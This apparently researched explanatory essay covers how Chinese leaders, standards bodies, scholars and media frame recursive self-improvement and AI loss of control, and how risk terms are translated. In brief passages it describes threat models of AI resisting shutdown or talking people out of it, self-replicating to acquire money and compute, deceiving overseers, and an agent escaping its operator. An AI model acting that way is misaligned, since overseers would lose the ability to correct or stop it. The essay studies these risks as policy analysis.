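# How Chinese-language public and academic debate frames self-improving AI and AI risk

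## What are recursive self-improvement and AI risk, and who discusses them in Chinese?

Recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进, usually shortened to RSI) means AI making better AI, so that each generation of systems speeds up the development of the next. The idea is nearly as old as AI research and was speculative for decades. By 2026 AI systems were writing most of the code at leading American laboratories, and an old argument about whether people could keep control of such a process had become political. That argument takes place in Chinese as well as in English. In mainland China, the participants include the country's leader, standards officials, computer scientists, company engineers and users of question-and-answer sites. They address different audiences, have very unequal standing and work under censorship.

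### From Good's argument to the partial loop of 2026

The British mathematician Irving John Good set out the classic argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆炸) would follow. The first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", which many quotations omit but *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) includes. Good had already written in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that the explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race.

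The speed of self-improvement is open to dispute, because Good's premises are consistent with both acceleration and slowdown. Suppose the first redesign takes a year. If each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of redesigns fits within two years. If each takes 50% longer than the last, progress continues but slows down. Eliezer Yudkowsky's work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute made RSI a central concern of safety research. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* notes that many people had questioned Good's conclusion, and treats the growth rate of "cognitive reinvestment" as an open problem.

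As of 2026, AI systems carry out only part of the self-improvement loop. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reserves the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) for a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy, and says Anthropic has not reached that point. It also reports that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a sceptical newsletter essay, reports that OpenAI's president gave a similar figure for OpenAI. On one fixed exercise, speeding up the training code of a small model, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

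People still choose the goals. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a session off course, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the best model's suggestion to what the researcher had done 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The share of work that AI directs has since grown. By August, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, up from none in February, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (2026). "Leading" means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision.

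Whether RSI has already begun depends on the definition. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some laboratories use the term whenever AI helps improve models, while others reserve it for a fully autonomous process. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told Fortune that researchers had for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. RSI has therefore been happening for years under the loose definition, but has not begun under the strict one. Chinese also has a looser and often favourable term, self-evolution (自我进化), so Chinese and English writers may seem to disagree about the future when they are only using different terms.

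Sceptics also doubt that the loop will close. *RSI Is the New AGI* cites shortages of data and computing power, and the gap between an agent that carries out an engineer's request and one that runs the whole enterprise. Anthropic also acknowledged that code review had become a bottleneck because its engineers could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. It said that its eightfold rise in code per engineer overstated the real gain in productivity. These objections concern how fast the loop could run, and are weaker evidence that people will keep control of the part they still control.

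### Loss of control, alignment and existential risk

Loss of control (失控) means that AI acts outside human direction and people cannot correct it. A faulty system that its operator can switch off does not qualify. RSI raises the danger because people understand less of the work as they do less of it, and faults may pass from one generation to the next. Anthropic described how rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more frequent and less understood as those models build successors. Scribner adds two other ways control could be lost. A system might resist shutdown because staying in operation serves its goal, and among systems that can copy themselves, those best at acquiring money and computing power would spread fastest. In everyday Chinese, 失控 describes anything that gets out of hand, so readers have to infer the stronger sense from context.

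Alignment (对齐) means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend or value. Good wrote in 1959 that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings". This is especially hard when supervisors can no longer judge the system's work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a small version of that problem, asking them to find ways for a weaker model to reliably supervise a stronger one. The company measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 in computing costs. People had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. Still, the experiment suggests that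 the automation that drives recursive self-improvement might also help make it safe.

Existential risk (生存风险) is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future. It could come from loss of control over AI or from deliberate misuse, such as using AI to make a biological weapon. Most conceivable losses of control would be far less severe. If a software agent escaped its operator and damaged a company's servers, for example, the harm would be serious but recoverable. English-language writers still disagree bitterly about how likely the extreme case is. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, told Fortune that handing AI research to AI was "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", while *RSI Is the New AGI* dismisses such fears as "at best unrealistic and at worst self-serving".

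### Who speaks in Chinese

The Communist Party leads the Chinese state, and its top leaders have the most influence on AI. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, is the senior official for science and technology below Xi Jinping. At Davos in January 2025, Ding called unchecked AI competition a "gray rhino", a probable but neglected threat, according to *AI Safety in China #19*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates the internet and generative AI, the foreign ministry responds to events abroad, and the Ministry of State Security issues warnings to the public.

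The Party also owns a press, whose outlets are ranked. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes *People's Daily* as the Party's official mouthpiece. *Providing “Chicken Soup for the Soul”*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, places the paper in the top tier with the Xinhua news agency and the broadcaster CCTV. *Guangming Daily* and *Economic Daily* are one level down, and the nationalist tabloid *Global Times* is lower still. The Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi* (求是), carries leaders' speeches and doctrinal essays.

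Much of the detailed official writing on AI risk comes from bodies that few outsiders have heard of. Technical Committee 260 (TC260) sets national cybersecurity standards. Since 2024 it has also issued a yearly AI safety framework under the CAC's guidance, most recently the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not hurried to write new binding law and keeps its influence through these updates. The best-known state think tank in the field is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). *ChinAI #343*, from political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter of translations, covers CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety and security.

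The state also funds the main research centres, including the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which work alongside Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The same people often hold several roles. For example, Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai laboratory and chairs an AI safety standards group that first met in March 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. The group's vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency team, a police research institute and a state security-testing centre.

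Companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot AI and Zhipu publish technical papers and safety pledges, and their researchers speak at public events. But most interested readers learn about the subject through intermediaries. On WeChat, a messaging and publishing app, the technology accounts AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心) have millions of followers each. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* rates such accounts as the best sources on four American essays about advanced AI, and finds the most engaged discussion on Zhihu (知乎), a question-and-answer site. Commercial outlets such as Huxiu (虎嗅) and Sina Finance cover AI as business news. Weibo carries short posts, Bilibili carries long videos, and Xiaohongshu, known abroad as RedNote, carries lifestyle advice, among other topics.

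### Levels of authority

Foreign readers have often treated these voices as one. After President-elect Donald Trump spoke by telephone with Taiwan's president in 2016, *The Guardian* ran a headline saying Chinese "state media" had urged a plan to take the island by force. The source was a *Global Times* editorial. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) opens with similar cases, then presents a scale based on the work of Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst of Chinese politics, and Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment.

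Miller held that authority depends on the issuer's rank in the institutional hierarchy. An editorial in *People's Daily* represents the paper and therefore the Party's Central Committee, while a scholar's signed column in the same paper does not. In his view, nothing in the *Global Times* is authoritative in any meaningful sense, because it is a commercial paper. Commentaries under pen names such as Zhong Sheng (钟声), a homophone of "voice of China", are harder to classify. Swaine first classed them as quasi-authoritative, but later placed them, at best, at the upper end of the non-authoritative group.

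Miller and Swaine wrote about diplomacy, but their principle also applies to AI, where standards bodies, laboratories and companies produce much of the relevant text. The examples for the top three levels below come from Lee's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026), which covers September 2026, when several American AI leaders called for a slowdown.

| Level | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show |
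|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Top leaders | Xi's statement in Washington that AI must stay under human control, in Lee | The line that everyone below must work within | How officials will apply it |
| 2. Ministries and regulators | The foreign ministry's dismissal of a slowdown as "fearmongering", in Lee | The government's position on the matter of the day | Technical judgement in other agencies |
| 3. Party and state media | The charge that a slowdown is a "Cold War playbook", in Lee | Themes the authorities promote or permit | Settled policy, unless outlet and byline both carry authority |
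| 4. Standards bodies and state think tanks | The preface to TC260's Framework 3.0, on AI that improves itself | How advisers close to the state understand a risk | The leadership's priorities, or binding law |
| 5. State-backed laboratories and scholars | Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of AI signing the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause | Ideas in circulation among experts | Government policy |
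| 6. Companies | Safety commitments by 17 firms in December 2024 | What firms will promise in public | What they do in private |
| 7. Commercial media and technology accounts | Coverage of the American scenario "AI 2027", with a likely readership above one million, in AI Frontiers | Which ideas reach interested readers | What readers conclude |
| 8. Social platforms | A state security guide to AI agents passing a million views on Xiaohongshu, in Concordia AI | What catches attention | The opinion of the population |

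More authoritative statements are not always more informative. Xi's sentence about human control is compatible with almost any policy. TC260 was far more specific in its preface, writing that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency in which models improve themselves recursively (自我递归提升), and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed their foresight and control. Bodies at the same level do not always agree either. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted in late 2025 that AGI, meaning AI with broad human-level ability, could escape control, but ranked the problem a medium-to-low priority because it thought it unlikely soon. The two texts came out months apart, which may explain part of the difference.

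Some texts belong to more than one level. China Daily reported on a commentary, published on the CAC's website, in which Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai laboratory, wrote that the 2025 framework protects national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Publication there implies official approval, but the wording is still Wang's. Expert debate can be lively, but Geopolitechs judges that much of it has had limited influence on what the government does.

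China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) points out that ten of the 17 firms that signed the December 2024 safety commitments also had input into state standards that test AI models for political conformity. When these firms promise "safety," they may mean preventing forbidden opinions as well as catastrophic accidents.

### Censorship and the limits of the evidence

Chinese authorities direct news coverage as well as delete it. Leaked instructions, which are hard to authenticate, often require outlets to run only Xinhua's copy on a sensitive story. The China Project cites one on China–US relations from the week before Trump's 2017 inauguration. Identical reports in twenty newspapers may therefore reflect one order. Weibo and WeChat users evade censors with coded language that takes deep cultural familiarity to decode, as Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes, so a foreign researcher's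 keyword search will miss some posts. Chatbots don't solve the problem, because the technical standards for generative AI include political requirements, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026).

Self-censorship is harder to see. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* suggests that shrewd experts avoid contradicting Party guidelines and some prominent people repeat messages on instruction, but that experts have considerable freedom where the leadership has not settled on a view. It also argues that Chinese scientists do not voice concern mainly to impress foreigners, since most of the statements it cites are in Chinese, on Chinese platforms, and many come from speeches that were given only to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad.

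People in mainland China can discuss AI risk publicly. All four American essays that AI Frontiers traced appeared to be freely accessible there, and the state-owned outlet The Paper (澎湃新闻) picked up two of them, though Chinese versions of such texts sometimes leave out passages about China. A Chinese scientist's public warning about superintelligence is therefore reasonable evidence that the scientist holds that view, especially if the warning came before any official line. The scarcity of public attacks on the Party's own AI programme, however, is very weak evidence that people support it.

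Most of the material comes from the mainland. Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore also have Chinese-language debates about AI, with separate media, laws and politics. The levels of authority above do not apply there, and a Taipei editorial or a Singaporean minister's speech is not evidence of opinion in Beijing.

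## Which Chinese words carry the debate, and what do they mean?

Much of the Chinese vocabulary of AI risk came from English, and nearly every term has a standard English equivalent. Translations can mislead, however, when a Chinese word already had other uses, in everyday speech or in Party policy, before writers on AI adopted it. A Chinese author can leave open which meaning is intended, but the translator has to choose one, and readers of the translation cannot see that the translator made a choice.

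| Term | Pinyin | Literal sense | Usual English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全 | anquan | freedom from danger | safety; security |
| 失控 | shikong | lose control | loss of control; out of control |
| 可控 | kekong | can be controlled | controllable |
| 安全可控 | anquan kekong | free from danger and controllable | safe (or secure) and controllable |
| 自主可控 | zizhu kekong | self-directed and controllable | independent (or indigenous) and controllable |
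| 对齐 | duiqi | line up evenly | alignment |
| 通用人工智能 | tongyong rengong zhineng | general-use artificial intelligence | artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
| 超级智能 | chaoji zhineng | super intelligence | superintelligence |
| 递归自我改进 | digui ziwo gaijin | recursive self-improvement | recursive self-improvement (RSI) |
| 自我进化 | ziwo jinhua | self-evolution | self-evolution |
| 自主迭代 | zizhu diedai | self-directed iteration | autonomous iteration |
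| 智能爆炸 | zhineng baozha | intelligence blows up | intelligence explosion |
| 智能爆发 | zhineng baofa | intelligence erupts | intelligence explosion; intelligence burst |
| 生存风险 | shengcun fengxian | survival risk | existential risk |

### 安全: safety and security in one word

English-speaking engineers use "safety" for preventing harm that a system may do to its surroundings, and "security" for preventing harm that its surroundings, especially attackers, may do to the system. Chinese computer scientists call both 安全 (anquan). Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (roughly, "this anquan is not that anquan"), illustrates the difference with a British example. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to stress national security and criminal misuse. The old and new names are identical in Chinese if a translator uses 安全 for both words.

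Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security" for 安全. In 2024 TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, issued a document titled 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求. Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, call it "Security Requirements", while another English translation has "Basic Safety Requirements". Both words fit the contents. In the passages Wasil and Durgin quote, TC260 orders firms to suspend users who enter illegal content three times in a row, and to be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves.

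安全 also has a political sense. Article 2 of the 2015 National Security Law, which Decoding China quotes, puts the state's power to govern first among the things to protect, ahead of the people's welfare. AI regulators apply the same priority to content. China Media Project found that a 2025 standard lists 31 "main safety and security risks" (主要安全风险), with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. A foreign reader who sees "AI safety standard" in a headline may instead expect tests for dangerous capabilities.

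Some writers use both "safety" and "security" for 安全. Sheehan (2024) writes "safety/security" in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* wherever the Chinese is ambiguous. The pledge that 17 firms signed in December 2024 is a 人工智能安全承诺 in Chinese and a commitment to "AI safety and security" in English. The Chinese safety scholars Wu, Wang and Shi (2026) abbreviate the pair to "SS" in *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*. The double form is accurate, but readers still don't know which meaning the author intended. Zhao would instead keep 安全 for safety and use 安保, a word for guarding people and premises, for security. The proposal wouldn't change the names of existing laws and standards, so official texts would stay ambiguous even if scholars adopted it.

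### 失控 and 可控: control of what, and by whom?

失控 means "loss of control", and drivers use it for a skidding car. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, opens by acknowledging that Chinese literature has no established definition of the word as applied to AI. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) calls for strict prevention of 威胁人类生存发展的失控风险, "loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development". The English half of the Tsinghua glossary translates 失控风险 as "uncontrolled risks", which suggests risks that nobody is managing, but the Chinese means the risk that people lose control of AI.

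TC260 also applies 失控 in the same framework to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons that terrorists obtain through AI. English-speaking specialists would call that misuse, since the system does what its user asks. Counting uses of 失控 in Chinese policy texts will therefore overstate how often officials discuss AI that escapes human control.

可控 ("controllable") has a separate history from 失控 ("loss of control"), though the two look like opposites. In DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that 可控 may refer to political control, to cybersecurity or to a preference for domestic technology. The word doesn't specify who has control, but in Chinese technology policy it is usually an authority. For example, DigiChina's *Lexicon* (2022) explains that the central bank's promise of "controllable anonymity"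 (可控匿名) for the digital yuan means that shops cannot see who is paying, but the authorities can trace suspicious payments.

Foreign companies encountered 安全可控 ("secure and controllable") as a trade problem years before anyone applied the phrase to rogue AI. The US-China Business Council complained in *Technology Security and IT in China* (2016) that officials promoted domestic products under this ambiguous label and discouraged foreign ones. Graham Webster told a US congressional commission that Chinese media had named eight American firms as "guardian warriors" embedded in China's networks, and that security-minded analysts contrasted them with "secure and controllable" systems. The phrase appeared in the 2019 draft of China's cybersecurity review rules, but according to DigiChina, the drafters replaced it with the much clearer "supply chain security" in the final 2020 version.

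自主可控 is mainly about dependence on foreign technology. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that China should build AI hardware and software that are 自主可控, meaning that no foreign supplier could cut them off. Translators disagree over whether 自主 means "independent" or "indigenous". DigiChina explains that those who prefer "independent" point to Xi's aim of ending reliance on outside technology. A worse mistake is possible in texts about AI, because 自主 is also the ordinary word for "autonomous". Framework 2.0, for example, warns of AI that might 自主获取外部资源, "autonomously acquire external resources". A careless translator could turn 自主可控 AI into "autonomous but controllable AI", which sounds like a position on machine autonomy rather than foreign supply.

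### One official phrase, two policies

Framework 2.0 contains the instruction 确保技术演进安全、可靠、可控. The Tsinghua glossary translates it almost word for word, saying that AI technology should evolve "in a safe, reliable, and controllable manner". A translator who wanted to make the meaning plainer could defend either of these:

1. Ensure that the technology develops safely and reliably, and that people can control it.
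2. Ensure that the technology's development is secure, reliable and under the authorities' control.

A reader of the first version would expect tests for dangerous capabilities, reliable ways to shut systems down, and perhaps a delay when a model fails its tests. That reader would also see an opening for cooperation, since every country has an interest in machines that people can switch off. A reader of the second version would expect licensing, content filters, vetted suppliers and Chinese chips. In this version, dependence on other countries is part of the danger, so faster domestic development makes AI more secure and foreign inspectors would make it less secure. If Beijing then spent heavily on its own chip industry, the second reader would think it was keeping its promise, though the first might think it had forgotten that promise.

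The context here supports the first version, because TC260 goes straight on to discuss loss-of-control risks and keeping AI under human control at all times. But Sheehan reports that senior leaders had used an almost identical formula for years in contexts that pointed to national security and sovereign control over AI, which supports the second. Other speeches combine the two. According to an English summary from China's State Council, a vice premier said in April 2026 that AI must stay "safe and controllable" and always under the control of humanity. The vice premier also called for self-reliance and an AI sector able to withstand outside pressure, so the phrase was probably meant in both senses.

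### 对齐: aligned with whose values?

对齐 means aligning text in a word processor, and in Chinese offices it is slang for getting colleagues to agree. Its use for AI was borrowed directly from English. Ben Murphy, translation lead at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, translates AI对齐 as "AI alignment" without further comment in the glossary he maintains (Murphy, in *CSET-ETO Chinese Technical Glossary*).

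"Alignment" is a correct translation of 对齐, but the word doesn't specify what a system should be aligned with. Framework 2.0 calls for principles of trustworthy AI that cover 价值对齐, "value alignment". Besides making models do what people intend, developers in China must bring them into line with official values. According to China Media Project, the 2025 standard requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which firms update monthly. One drafting body helped write sample questions that cover both terrorism and Taiwan's democratisation. Engineers can use the same training methods to make a model refuse to explain a nerve agent or to discuss Taiwan, so a company that reports progress on 对齐 may be referring to either.

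对齐 (alignment) can also refer to keeping AI under human control, so it would be just as wrong to read it as a polite word for censorship. TC260 used 价值对齐 (value alignment) in a passage about such control. Chinese scholars also write about superalignment, the problem of aligning systems more capable than their supervisors, and a list of forbidden topics would not solve that. The surest guide to what a developer means by 对齐 is what the developer measured.

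### 通用人工智能 and 超级智能

In April 2023 the Politburo announced that China should 重视通用人工智能发展, "attach importance to the development of" 通用人工智能. The standard translation of this term is "artificial general intelligence", and Wasil and Durgin began their search for Chinese statements on extreme risk with it. But 通用 also means "for general use", as in a universal charger, and "general-purpose AI" could describe a chatbot already on sale. Sheehan translates the same adjective as "general-purpose" when a *People's Daily* writer applies it to large models. From this sentence alone, the Politburo could have meant that China should aim for human-level machines or that it should support the industry that had released ChatGPT five months earlier.

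超级智能 ("superintelligence") is less ambiguous in serious writing. The philosopher Yang Qingfeng uses it in the title of a 2025 article on the catastrophic risks of superintelligence, 超级智能灾难性风险及多元应对. *Superintelligence development* (Jin, 2026), an English version of a *People's Daily* interview, distinguishes superintelligence from AGI by presenting it as a further goal. Keyword searches are less reliable, because Chinese companies sell products called 超级智能体 ("super agents"), a name that contains all four characters of 超级智能. English recently acquired a similar ambiguity. *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (CNA, 2026) reports that President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.

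### Self-improvement, and the two explosions

递归自我改进 ("recursive self-improvement") is a technical loanword that leaves little room for misunderstanding, but many Chinese texts on the subject use other terms. In the preface to Framework 3.0, TC260 wrote 自我递归提升, which swaps the order of "recursive" and "self" and uses a different verb. A search for the standard term would therefore miss one of the most important official statements.

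自我进化 ("self-evolution") is broader than "recursive self-improvement". 进化 is the biological term for evolution, and its first character means "forward", which gives it a hopeful tone. A developer may use 自我进化 for an agent that keeps notes on its mistakes and performs better the next day, with no change to the underlying model. 自主迭代 is broader still. Chinese technology companies commonly use 迭代 to mean releasing the next version of a product, so the phrase may describe a model that updates itself or, because 自主 can also mean independent of other countries, a firm that develops new versions without foreign help. Translating either term as "recursive self-improvement" adds a claim the author may not have made.

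The English wording is also confusing. The Tsinghua glossary uses "evolves" for 演进, the gradual development of a technology by people, and "evolutionary drift" for 演化, a change in an AI agent's own behaviour. In Wasil and Durgin's translation, TC260's 2024 document mentions models able to "self-modify", but a system can modify itself without improving.

智能爆炸 is the established translation of Good's "intelligence explosion". 爆炸 means an explosion, such as a bomb's, while 爆发 is used for volcanic eruptions, outbreaks of war or disease, and bursts of energy or sales. 智能 is also the "smart" in the Chinese for "smartphone", so 智能爆发 can suggest a boom in smart products. The choice between 爆炸 and 爆发 became important in November 2026, when the Party journal *Qiushi* warned of a 智能爆发 in which AI might threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) translates the phrase as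 "intelligence explosion" and adds that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst".

"Explosion" is the better translation there because the passage concerns a threat to the survival of the species, which a boom in smart products would not pose. But since Good, the English term has also implied a mechanism, self-improvement, which 爆发 does not. A 2021 paper by Gao Wen of Peking University and colleagues provides firmer evidence of that meaning. Wasil and Durgin quote its warning that an intelligence explosion would by default be catastrophic, and Sheehan's account of the paper gives recursive self-improvement as the route to such an explosion. Because the paper includes the mechanism, the translation does not depend on one character.

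In 2025, TC260's Framework 2.0 had used a third word, 跃迁, the physics term for a quantum jump, to describe a sudden jump in AI's intelligence. The Chinese text says only that such a jump cannot be ruled out (不排除), while the Tsinghua translation says AI "may undergo" one, which sounds slightly more like a forecast.

### Existential, ontological and catastrophic risk

生存 means staying alive or staying in business, so a rent increase can pose a 生存 risk to a small company. Most writers on AI use it to mean the survival of humanity, as in Framework 2.0's phrase about threats to 人类生存发展, human "survival and development". Chinese statements on human rights often pair the same words, and official translators render 生存 there as "subsistence", so the framework's wording could cover mass impoverishment as well as extinction. The wording is also less direct than the English "existential risk" in conveying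 that humanity might survive and still permanently lose its future.

*Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (Yang, 2025) sorts the concepts by academic discipline. Philosophers speak of an "existential problem", social scientists of "ontological risk" and scientists of "catastrophic risk" (灾难性风险). The first two are easy to confuse in English because both derive from words for being. In philosophy, an existential problem may concern the meaning of human life beside a superior intelligence, which is a serious question even if nobody dies. Sociologists use "ontological security" for people's confidence that their world is stable and continuous, which a machine could undermine long before it physically endangered anyone.

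Yang chose the scientists' term for the title. The article is about a superintelligence that might talk people out of shutting it down or copy itself to survive, so "catastrophic" here does not mean something milder than "existential", as an English-speaking reader might assume. People can also agree that AI is dangerous while disagreeing about what the danger is. Dong (2025), in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, describes Chinese, American and European listeners in Shanghai nodding gravely as Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI might threaten human survival, and calls their consensus "apparent".

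### When context is enough

Context often settles what 安全 means. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy, called for 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The official English is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates it more directly as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The clause comes in a subsection on public security, after food, drugs and biosafety, while AI-generated content has a separate section. Sheehan confidently concludes from this placement that 安全 here does not mean censorship.

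Sheehan could not determine which large-scale dangers the leadership had in mind, even from the whole document and its commentaries. An official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a *People's Daily* article pointed to the most advanced models.

Context clarifies terms best in long technical documents, but slogans spread more widely, and many important phrases appear with much less context. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) cites Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative on the need to raise AI's 安全性、可靠性、可控性、公平性 (safety or security, reliability, controllability and fairness). The list doesn't specify which kind of 安全 or control is meant. Titles, institute names, survey questions and quotations that journalists take from speeches have the same problem.

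Zhao has another answer, drawn from engineering. Explaining a word in one conversation does not correct the forms, checklists and databases where an organisation records its risks. Zhao imagines a self-driving car whose makers argue that they have dealt with every identified hazard. An attacker gets a false software update past the signature check and changes how the car perceives the road. If the review papers list this only as a 安全 problem, the reviewers may recheck the hazard analysis and never ask who might attack the car.

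### Bilingual glossaries

Diplomats and scientists have tried to define the difficult terms in advance. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua CISS have held unofficial talks on AI and national security since 2019. Each side writes its own definitions so that the other can see what it means. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) began with terms about weapons, and risk terms came later. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed 20 risk terms and each defined nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Tsinghua CISS released its paper on 失控 ("loss of control") on 20 January 2026. Brookings added one term to its own list the same day, presumably the same one.

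The two definitions of that term only partly overlap. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines it as a situation in which "humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system", and names deception, self-improvement and self-replication among the possible causes. For Li Qiang, the military lawyer who wrote the Tsinghua paper, control is lost if people cannot effectively supervise and intervene, or if the system fails to pursue the goals people intended. The second condition is much broader. A customer-service bot that gives refunds to everyone, but that its owner can switch off in a second, would count as a loss of control under Li's definition but not under the American one. Li's definition leaves out self-improvement, although the passage from Framework 2.0 that Li used as a reference mentions sudden leaps in intelligence and self-replication.

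Li also borrows two tests that international lawyers use to decide whether a state controls an armed group. "Overall control" requires the state to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions as well as fund or equip it. The stricter test, "effective control", requires proof of direct orders for the particular acts. Applied to AI, the stricter test would mean that much of what software agents already do is not under their owners' control, since owners set a task and leave the individual steps to the agent.

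The Brookings definition of controllability covers understanding, regulating and managing a system's decisions and output, but not independence from foreign suppliers, which is one of the main things Chinese officials mean by 可控. The American definition of existential risk is stranger, covering any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or about 1.6 billion people, or would immediately make half of global infrastructure unusable, even temporarily. A worldwide power and network failure lasting a day could qualify, although humanity would recover. Catastrophic risk has the same thresholds, applied to a single nation. The two terms therefore differ in geographical scale in this glossary, whereas Yang assigns them to different disciplines.

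Brookings stresses that none of its definitions is official. American and Chinese specialists have gone further on nuclear security. After 20 years of discussions on arms control and related subjects, they jointly settled the roughly 1,000 terms in the National Research Council's *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008). The National Academies and the same group of Chinese arms-control scientists are now preparing a similar volume on cybersecurity. For AI, the two sides have so far published separate definitions of a few dozen terms.

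## What do the Chinese Party and state say about AI escaping human control?

In September 2024, Chinese standards officials first included AI escaping human control in a national safety framework, as a scenario they could not rule out. Xi Jinping later discussed the subject publicly, and in November 2026 a writer in the Party's theoretical journal reported signs that the most advanced models were already escaping human constraints. The rules Chinese companies must follow have changed much less than the way the Party and state describe the risk.

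### The safety framework, 2024 to 2026

The change is easiest to follow in TC260's yearly AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, identifies the September 2024 edition as the first with an explicit loss-of-control scenario. TC260 wrote that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with people for control. Self-awareness is an odd item to include, because the usual English-language argument about why AI might resist shutdown depends on its goals and doesn't require it to be self-aware.

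The September 2025 edition, Framework 2.0, added that a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence might lead AI to acquire resources, replicate and seek power. TC260 also added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert interpretation later published on the CAC's website, the principle guards against AI "breaking loose" and threatening human survival and development. TC260 tied the principle to value alignment and to keeping AI under human control at all times, which are aims rather than procedures.

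Framework 3.0 followed in September 2026, and its preface describes a self-accelerating tendency in models that improve themselves. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) gives a softer version, in which AI "may" show such a trend. The preface calls for monitoring the speed and direction of this process, but doesn't limit how much AI research a company may hand over to AI. Nicolas Miailhe, a French specialist in AI governance, praised the new edition in The Paper's *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？* (2026) for clearly naming loss of control and malicious use, but added that China's governance system still needed to go deeper.

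Over the three editions, TC260 first described a machine that seizes resources, then the leap that would enable it to do so, and finally the recursive improvement that could produce the leap. Its description of the risk has become much more specific than the measures it proposes in response.

None of this commits the leadership, because TC260 is a standards body. Some figures nearer to government have used stronger words. In March 2026 Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, spoke at a forum hosted by a think tank of the State Council, China's cabinet. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary (2026), Li said that people must resolutely prevent AI from developing abilities beyond human control. Taken literally, that would forbid building such a system, whereas the framework would only manage the risk. But Li had left the ministry, and in the same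 speech proposed moving from "AGI anxiety" to the joint evolution of people and machines.

### Xi Jinping takes up the subject

Xi raised loss of control at least twice in 2026. The earlier occasion was a Politburo study session in January, according to Rebecca Arcesati in DigiChina's forum. Outsiders see only summaries of these closed sessions. Xi was discussing future technologies in general, so the remark shows that the term 失控 ("loss of control") had reached the top leadership, but not that he was thinking mainly of AI.

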